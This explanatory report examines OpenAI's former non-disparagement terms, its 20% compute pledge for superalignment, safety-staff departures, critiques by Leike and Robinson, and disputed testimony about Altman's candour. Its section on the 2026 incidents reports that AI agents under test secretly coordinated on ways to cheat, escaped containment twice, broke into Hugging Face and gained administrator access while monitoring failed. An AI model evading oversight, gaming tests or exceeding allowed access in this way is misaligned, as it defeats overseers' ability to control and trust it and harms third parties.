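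Kwon is in a weaker position because the separation letter was meant to tell people what they had to sign and what would happen if they didn't, and it stated the threat in plain language. If he signed it before the team's "catch" in about April 2024, he had already put his name to the threat by then. If he signed it afterwards, OpenAI was still sending out a term it had decided was wrong. Company representatives were also repeating the threat by email, and one told an employee that it was "true for everyone". The documents therefore contradict any suggestion that nobody in senior management knew about the terms, whatever Altman himself knew.

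In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Altman had told a staff meeting that he knew nothing of the clause, Futurism reported, and Vox published the documents with his signature soon afterwards.

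Markov had financial interests on both sides. He worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI responded that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and mentioned in passing that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. It did not address what Markov had said about Altman.

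The declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told staff, since Markov was describing a meeting of his own employer. It is weaker evidence that Altman was lying, because Markov seems to have inferred that from the same signatures everyone else had seen. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her, so the declaration was never tested in court. Altman later defended his honesty while testifying about his dealings with Musk (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). What he knew about the exit terms is still unresolved.

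### A fix already under way

Altman and Kwon both said that OpenAI had begun correcting the paperwork about a month before Vox's first report. That would be mid-April 2024, roughly when Kokotajlo left without signing. Their claim is plausible, because his willingness to lose nearly $2 million rather than sign could well have prompted OpenAI to review its contracts.

However, there is little evidence beyond the leaders' word that a revision had begun by April. OpenAI has not published a revised draft from that month, and its spokesperson did not mention a revision when Piper asked on 17 May whether the policy had changed. On 22 May the company said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". That statement fits equally well with an unfinished revision already under way and with one that began after the press called.

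Even if OpenAI was already fixing its exit paperwork, as Altman said, that would not have excused much. New paperwork protects people who leave in future, and most of those affected had already signed. Altman first offered to let them contact him, so former employees who feared retaliation first had to identify themselves to the chief executive. OpenAI promised a general release only on 22 May, as Vox was publishing the documents.

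### The releases

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses or non-solicitation clauses, which typically ban recruiting former colleagues, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI would leave non-disparagement clauses out of new exit papers.

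The release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described it as covering "a majority" of past employees. The exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff under contract, because mutual terms usually come from negotiation and senior people are better placed to negotiate. There is a fair reason for the exception, since a company that cancels its half of a mutual promise leaves the other person unprotected from its criticism, but OpenAI could have offered each of these former employees the choice of ending the agreement on both sides.

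Outsiders also found it hard to check which former employees OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one, and by 30 May had found five who said publicly that the company had released them. The other former employees may have had nothing to say, or may not have wanted to say it publicly.

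The release removed the main threat to people with one-sided agreements. Hilton publicly described his agreement the day after the letters went out, and he and Kokotajlo both signed the *Right to Warn* letter by name on 4 June. They still had to keep OpenAI's internal documents confidential.

A release could not make up for the time former employees had spent silent. Hilton had signed a little over a year before his release. In November 2023, while he was bound, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and then reinstated him within days. Former employees who could have supported or disputed the board's complaint had to weigh speaking against losing their equity. Nobody can tell how many would have spoken, or on which side, but OpenAI's contracts may have kept evidence from the journalists, investors and remaining staff who were judging Altman's candour.

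### Who could sell

The May letters did not change the rules on tender offers. OpenAI had held three tender offers since 2021, and in at least two of them former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former employees usually sold months after current staff, and those who had joined competitors could not take part in the official offer.

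Asked about this in June, OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. If that is accurate, the company never carried out its threat to shut people out for refusing to sign. But staff were asking who counted as eligible, how much they could sell and when, and OpenAI's statement about price did not cover those questions.

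OpenAI gave a better explanation for treating competitors' employees separately. It said the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that in earlier rounds this had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. That is a good reason to keep a competitor's employee out of a particular sale, but it doesn't explain why someone who had left to teach could sell only a fifth as much as a former colleague.

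OpenAI changed the rules later that month, in a document described by CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| Issue | Before June 2024 | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on sales | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff, in at least two offers | The same limit for both |
| Former staff at competitors | Excluded from official tender offers | Treated like other former staff |
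| Forced buyback at "fair market value" | Allowed at OpenAI's sole discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise the documents |
| More sellers than buyers | Former staff usually sold later | Current staff have priority |
| Rounds for donating equity to charity, with tax benefits | Former staff could be left out | Not addressed |

The changes seem to have lasted. Fortune (2024) reported in December that a new tender offer was going ahead under the looser rules, and that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found a competitor, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he owned. Clark (2025) reported in August that current and former employees planned to sell $6 billion in stock together to SoftBank and other investors, at a $500 billion valuation. Equity is now a much weaker way to keep former staff quiet, though OpenAI still decides when a sale takes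 place.

### The complaint to the SEC

The new exit terms also left open whether the old ones had been legal. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a formal complaint against OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the agency to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. The SEC can pay people whose tips lead to large penalties. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office released the letter, said OpenAI's practices also appeared to discourage staff from claiming that money.

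OpenAI responded in a statement, reprinted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Both points may be true, but neither addresses the whistleblowers' complaint, which was about what people had already signed. A policy on the company's intranet may not reassure an employee who has signed a frightening contract, and removing a clause in May 2024 does not make its use in 2023 lawful.

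On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements, a list of SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, all by 15 August. The last request was important because requiring staff to ask permission would itself deter many of them from reporting. Neither OpenAI's answers nor any SEC decision on the complaint appears to be public, so the legality of the old agreements remains untested.

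OpenAI did make its position clearer for current staff. In a policy dated October 2024, it said that it does not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns or providing documents to the authorities, and that it forbids retaliation even when a concern raised in good faith turns out to be wrong (OpenAI, 2024). It announced a revised version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy concedes in substance what the whistleblowers had asked for, and future employees can quote it if the company acts differently.

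### Anthropic's exit terms

Anthropic had a milder form of the same problem. In mid-2024 a critic wrote online that the company had asked at least one employee to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. But he acknowledged that its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses by default, as had some employment contracts outside the United States, and that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission.

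His distinction about equity matters because an employee who turned down Anthropic's agreement lost only the severance, while one who turned down OpenAI's risked losing years of pay. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic threatened vested equity, and the critic himself said he knew of no such threat. Companies also tend to offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, which would mean many who resigned never saw the clause.

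McCandlish was less accurate about secrecy. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that his own agreement had been entirely clear in forbidding him to mention it. McCandlish then promptly corrected himself, writing that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement.

Anthropic said it had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024, two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI. It told the public only when a critic raised the matter a month later. It promised not to enforce the clause against people who had already signed if they raised safety concerns. This promise was narrower than OpenAI's release, because former employees could not be sure it covered criticism of Anthropic's treatment of staff or its commercial conduct. At least one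 person got a full release after asking.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic continued to honour mutual agreements. But McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was now free to say so, even if the agreement had required secrecy. Former Anthropic employees can therefore tell journalists whether they are bound by one.

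## OpenAI's replies to Jan Leike and David Robinson on safety

On 17 May 2024, the day Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, Jan Leike explained on X why he had resigned, complaining that the company was neglecting safety. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit with a broader complaint about its culture. In its public replies, OpenAI mostly offered reassurance. It did not attack either man's record or motives, or call any of their specific claims false.

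### What Leike claimed

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, about 25 people who studied how to control future systems much more capable than humans.

The easiest of Leike's claims to check was about compute, or computing power, which mostly means time on specialised chips. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, and it was getting "harder and harder" to do the research. OpenAI budgets its chips and knows which requests it turns down, so it could have quickly confirmed or denied this.

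Leike's best-known charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported it the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Dated test and launch records could settle part of the charge, but Leike didn't name a product that OpenAI had released too early. Honest colleagues could disagree about whether a company's culture puts safety second, because the answer depends on how they weigh hundreds of decisions.

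In the rest of the thread, Leike gave his own judgements. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes his view that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to preparing for the next generations of models, and his concern that OpenAI wasn't on course to be ready. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which gave OpenAI a chance to question his motives, but its leaders praised him instead.

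### What Altman and Brockman answered

Sam Altman replied first in a short post that said Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". On 18 May Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer statement signed by him and Altman. *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* made several points that can be compared with Leike's.

| What the leaders said | What it answered | Kind of reply |
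| --- | --- | --- |
| Leike was right that there was "a lot more to do" (Altman's post) | His judgement that OpenAI was doing too little, but no specific claim | Concession |
| OpenAI had publicised AI's risks, called for international governance and helped develop tests for catastrophic risks | Nothing that Leike had disputed | Reassurance |
| Its teams did "a great deal of work" to release GPT-4 safely, and had since improved monitoring for abuse | The charge that products came first, for one product | Reply on the facts, without details |
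| It had adopted a Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, in 2023 | The charge about processes: a process existed, whether or not staff had time to follow it | Reply on the facts, without details |
| It was "ok" if meeting the safety bar delayed releases | The charge that products came first, but only for future products | Reassurance |
| Safe future systems would take "an enormous amount of foundational work" | His view that much remained undone | Concession |

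Altman and Brockman did not mention compute or explain why OpenAI had just disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its members. The unsolved problems they listed included "scalable oversight" (using AI to help people supervise other AI), which had been part of that team's research plan.

In the statement, the leaders disagreed with Leike on substance, although they didn't present it as a disagreement. He wanted more preparation for systems that did not exist yet, while they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and more reliance on "empirical understanding". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. That strategy is defensible, since people who study hypothetical systems can spend years on problems that never arise, but it doesn't address Leike's complaint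 that his team couldn't get enough chips.

### How to read the 20% pledge

OpenAI had publicly promised compute ten months earlier in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors. It worded the promise in two ways. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI announced a new team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

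The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people thought it also covered compute acquired later. The difference grows as OpenAI keeps buying chips. If its compute grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

The wording also doesn't specify how much compute OpenAI had to provide each year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. To compare them, suppose the compute secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year.

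| Reading | Units owed each year | Total over four years | When outsiders could call it broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 | After the first year |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | 20 | After the first year |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 or 2 for three years, then 14 to 17 | 20 | July 2027 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the work almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its promise, and in December 2026 it would still have seven months left. Leike shares some responsibility for this ambiguity because he helped write the announcement. He seems to have expected a generous reading, since he tweeted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

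### What the team received

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn published accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It drew on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for "flex" compute, the extra capacity available between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

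Five sources supported Leike's account and said the shortage had worsened after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. That weakens the suggestion that managers were punishing the team for Sutskever's vote, but it also means the shortage lasted longer than Leike had said.

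These sources may not have been independent of Leike, since some could have been teammates who shared his grievance. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. Still, they described a specific budgeting process and named two executives, and OpenAI could easily have denied either detail if it were false. Leike claimed only that his team was sometimes short of compute, and that claim is well supported.

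*The New Yorker* published a more precise figure in an April 2026 investigation of Altman. It found that the team had received only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the July 2023 amount, the team received less than half of what the evenly spread reading required, but the gap is smaller if it is a share of a later total, which had grown several times over. Either way, it is far below what most readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected.

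### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to put "20 percent of its computing resources" into AI safety research, and if not, what the real percentage was. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), misstated the pledge. It left out that the 20 percent applied only to computing resources "secured to date", which made the promise sound bigger, and it referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment, which made the promise easier to keep.

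Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. He said the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and promised to uphold the 20% commitment (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post quoted by NDTV, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

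Kwon and Altman were right that OpenAI had not promised all the compute to one team, since OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But they were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which the announcement described as "in addition to existing work" on making current products such as ChatGPT safer and on problems such as misuse and bias. The announcement therefore contradicts Altman's "as we said last july". If routine safety work on each new version of ChatGPT counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet its pledge without doing any extra research on superintelligence.

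OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures for either version of the pledge, so its claim to be upholding the commitment is untested.

### How many safety staff left

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left that year, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI calls this work AGI safety, and uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said of the departures.

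OpenAI replied a day after the article appeared. It said it was proud to have built "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial. It knew who worked for it but neither confirmed nor corrected the numbers.

Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was partly relying on what friends still at the company told him. But Goldman named eight people who had left besides Leike and Sutskever, and those ten account for most of the drop. It is less clear what the estimate shows about OpenAI, because Kokotajlo could not say why everyone had left, and AI researchers change jobs often. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. His count also covered only a narrow group. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, had reported in May that "many dozens" of OpenAI employees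 still worked on AI safety, most of whom would not have been among his 30.

OpenAI kept reorganising the teams that remained. Miles Brundage, who led a team on how the company and society should prepare for advanced AI, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI dissolved the team, and Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. The company had set up a small Mission Alignment team in September 2024, which it disbanded in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week that month.

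A company can disband a team and still continue its work. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that OpenAI may have been right to move the Superalignment researchers into its main research division, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team could, but outsiders can't count them or tell how much compute they get. Tech Brew reported that Altman told *The New Yorker* OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a statement too vague to test.

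### Robinson's argument

Robinson explained why he left in an essay *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, which he wrote made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left around the time OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information, but no report has connected the two events.

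Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the central passages of the essay. Robinson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI improves safety by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". It looks for problems and strengthens its guardrails in response.
2. A company that works this way has to wait for problems to appear, so the approach "guarantees periodic failures".
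3. The failures get bigger as AI systems become more capable.
4. AI companies should therefore work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough planning and redundancy that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

He thought culture was the main obstacle, more than any missing rule. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, and that he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He wanted stronger incentives for safety to come from outside the company.

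The dispute turns on whether a company can learn enough from small failures to prevent large ones. OpenAI has long bet that it can. Axios described its strategy as getting the technology into many people's hands so that flaws show up quickly, and Altman and Brockman described the same idea in 2024 as a "tight feedback loop." Aviation partly supports both sides. Airlines are very safe now partly because investigators studied decades of crashes, but each crash did limited damage. Robinson's argument is strongest where a single failure could be too destructive to learn from, so its force depends on how dangerous one expects AI systems to become.

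Robinson was well placed to describe OpenAI's safety reports and the pace of its launches, but less so to say whom it had hired, because he might not have met every colleague. OpenAI could have answered his point about hiring by naming a safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power. Robinson disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, and added that the decision to speak out was "mine alone".

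### OpenAI's answer to Robinson

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was keeping its models' abilities within what it could "safely manage and secure". He added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said changes under way included tighter security in research environments, more work with outside evaluators, and real-time monitoring meant to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

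OpenAI's reply to Robinson was better than its reply to Leike because parts of it can be checked. The claim about pausing held up. In the weeks before Robinson's essay, OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, The News International reported. Those are expensive decisions for a company competing to release the best model. They also support what Altman and Brockman said in 2024 about accepting delays, though OpenAI acted only after a serious failure.

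However, Robinson had said that OpenAI found problems by having them. A pause after an incident fits that description, as does a list of improvements to monitoring that had recently failed. Pusateri's point about pausing was therefore true but largely irrelevant, because Robinson hadn't said that OpenAI never slowed down or fixed anything. A week later, Robinson was still telling NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

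The two sides agree that AI companies need some outside pressure. OpenAI has called for mandatory national regulation of the most capable models, with independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents, and has urged Congress to act before it adjourns. Such regulation would supply some of the pressure Robinson wanted, although he also thought new laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

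### When reassurance is a fair answer

A company often has good reasons to answer in general terms. Its compute allocation is commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use the figures to guess what it is training and when it will finish. Refused requests for chips also involve specific managers and projects, and discussing them in public may make staff less frank in future. Leike's thread needed a quick response, and nobody can audit a safety programme in a day.

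A claim that a company's culture is broken is even harder to discuss, because no document can refute it. If OpenAI had listed every launch it had delayed, Robinson could have replied that there should have been more. A flat denial would also have insulted employees who agreed with him. An honest company in that position might well describe what it is changing, as Pusateri did.

This defence works better for the reply to Robinson than for the reply to Leike. OpenAI chose to publish the 20% figure in 2023, partly to recruit researchers. It could have reported progress as a percentage of the pledge without revealing how many chips it owned, or at least explained which reading of the 20% it intended. It had chances to do so when Kahn asked for comment and when the senators wrote. It could also have said whether Kokotajlo's estimate was roughly right without disclosing anything sensitive.

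### The incidents of 2026

By the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI had disclosed that it had failed to contain AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) during testing. In May and June 2026, agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills set up a secret message board to share ways of cheating, and eventually found a route to the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the compromised system, but two days later the agents got out again, unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The company gave this account at a security conference in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

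OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach. Fortune (2026) concluded from it that the company's monitoring had been inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI said it had since improved its monitoring, including its checks on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Bot Mutiny reported that by early October OpenAI was also paying more than $500,000 a day to search its records for other unintended activity. That spending suggests real effort, but also that OpenAI had known little about what its agents were doing.

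This sequence closely matches Robinson's description of trial and error, since staff found a problem, fixed it and then had a worse one. It fits the word "culture" less well, because a careful organisation can also misjudge a new kind of system, and the breakouts happened during internal tests, which are supposed to find dangerous behaviour before release. The second escape is stronger evidence for Robinson than the first, because by then OpenAI knew its agents could get out and still couldn't tell when they did.

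The incidents also raised doubts about the Preparedness Framework, which Altman and Brockman had cited in 2024 as a way to make safety work more systematic. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), safety experts said that the models behind the Hugging Face attack may have crossed into a risk category that required a temporary halt under OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models by early October, but the breach happened in July.

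### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", a description close to the one Leike and Robinson had given.

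No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations. Bonta's lawyers make them "on information and belief", meaning they think the claims are true but have yet to prove them. The passage on culture adds little to the evidence for Leike or Robinson. Elsewhere, the complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees, so the state may have based its view partly on what it heard from the same critics.

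Some of the other allegations are more useful because they are specific. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's summary, and the 80 events may range from trivial to serious, but OpenAI could easily expose the admission if it were invented. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems and that the company broke its own internal policies. If the figure of 80 is right, it is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's assurance that OpenAI was keeping its models within what it could safely manage.

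In the lawsuit, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, possibly in violation of the law, by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If a court agrees, companies will have a reason to be careful with general statements about safety as well as with specific denials.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for withholding some details, since a full account of how its agents broke into other systems could help attackers. Discovery would limit how much it can withhold. The case concerns testing in 2026, so it probably won't establish how much compute Leike's team received. But it could show whether employees warned managers about the test environment before July, and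 how the managers responded.

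## OpenAI's former directors and executives, and the evidence given under oath

Discovery in a different lawsuit has already produced sworn evidence about an older dispute at OpenAI, over whether Sam Altman was honest with the directors who fired him in November 2023. Two of his main critics, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and were never employees. The other two, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, were senior staff who left in 2024. Sutskever was also a director. Toner and McCauley knew firsthand what Altman had told the board but relied on people like Sutskever and Murati to learn what was happening inside the company.

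### The charge and Toner's examples

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, had signed the decision to remove Altman a day earlier. They gave the public no examples. Altman returned within days, and all the signatories except D'Angelo left the board.

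Toner finally gave examples in late May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She made four specific claims about Altman:

1. He did not tell the board in advance that OpenAI was launching ChatGPT in November 2022, and directors learned of it on Twitter.
2. He did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
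3. On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
4. After she published a research paper that upset him, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair when Altman returned, replied in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed out that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the firing, and that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. A few days later, Taylor and another director, Lawrence Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

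ChatGPT did use an existing model, which may have made its launch less risky, but that was irrelevant to Toner's complaint that directors weren't told about the launch in advance. Taylor and Summers's experience of Altman was also limited to the period after his return, when he had good reason to be careful with his board.

The employees' support is also weak evidence of Altman's candour. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and the first name on it was Murati's, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Many employees also had money at stake because the firing coincided with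 a tender offer for their shares, as TechCrunch noted in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

### What WilmerHale examined

Taylor's reply relied mainly on the WilmerHale review. He said in an update published by OpenAI (2023) that he and Summers had chosen the firm and overseen its work. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary.

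WilmerHale concluded that the board had fired Altman because of a "loss of trust" between them, not because of concerns about the company's finances, product safety or pace of development, The Japan Times (2024) reported. It found no wrongdoing that would have required the board to fire him. Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale also found the directors had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The summary criticised the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

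All of this is compatible with Toner's account. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misled them or because they misunderstood him. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. A finding that the board did not have to fire Altman also does not settle whether he had told it the truth. Taylor cited the review accurately, but its published findings did not address Toner's examples.

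OpenAI never published a full report, and there may not be one. OODA Loop's account refers to lawyers submitting a report, while Tech Brew, summarising *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation of Altman, said the inquiry produced no written report. Outsiders therefore can't check whether WilmerHale investigated each of Toner's claims, what Altman said in response, or whose account the lawyers believed.

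They also can't easily judge how independent the review was. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director and Taylor had mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. According to Piedmont Exedra, Altman testified that one condition of his return had been a new board that was stable and "would work with me".

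### Sutskever's memo

Much of the missing detail emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so his lawyers had reason to emphasize anything that made Altman look dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers could question the same witnesses, and they also used discovery to seek documents from advocacy groups that were not parties to the case.

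In a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had wanted them to fire Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and he thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear".

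Sutskever repeated the accusation at trial in May 2026 and said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he agreed that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked where his claims had come from. His answers revealed how little he had checked.

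| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman misreported Jason Kwon's opinion about a safety review | Screenshots from Murati | He did not ask Kwon |
| The startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Stripe, a payments company, had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
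| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticised him | Material from Murati, including her written review of Altman | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | He knew firsthand what Altman had told him |

Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named, that he had "fully believed" Murati, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". These answers favour OpenAI because they mean Sutskever and Murati were not independent witnesses to most of the events in the memo. His belief adds little evidence beyond her account where he was repeating what she had told him.

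Sutskever's financial interests make his criticism of Altman more credible, though, because he had nothing obvious to gain by calling OpenAI's chief executive a liar. He had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares in November 2023, judging by a message Heath described, and he still had a stake when he testified. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

### Murati's testimony

Murati's own evidence matters more than the memo because she described conversations she took part in. In a recorded deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026, she said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had at times deceived her.

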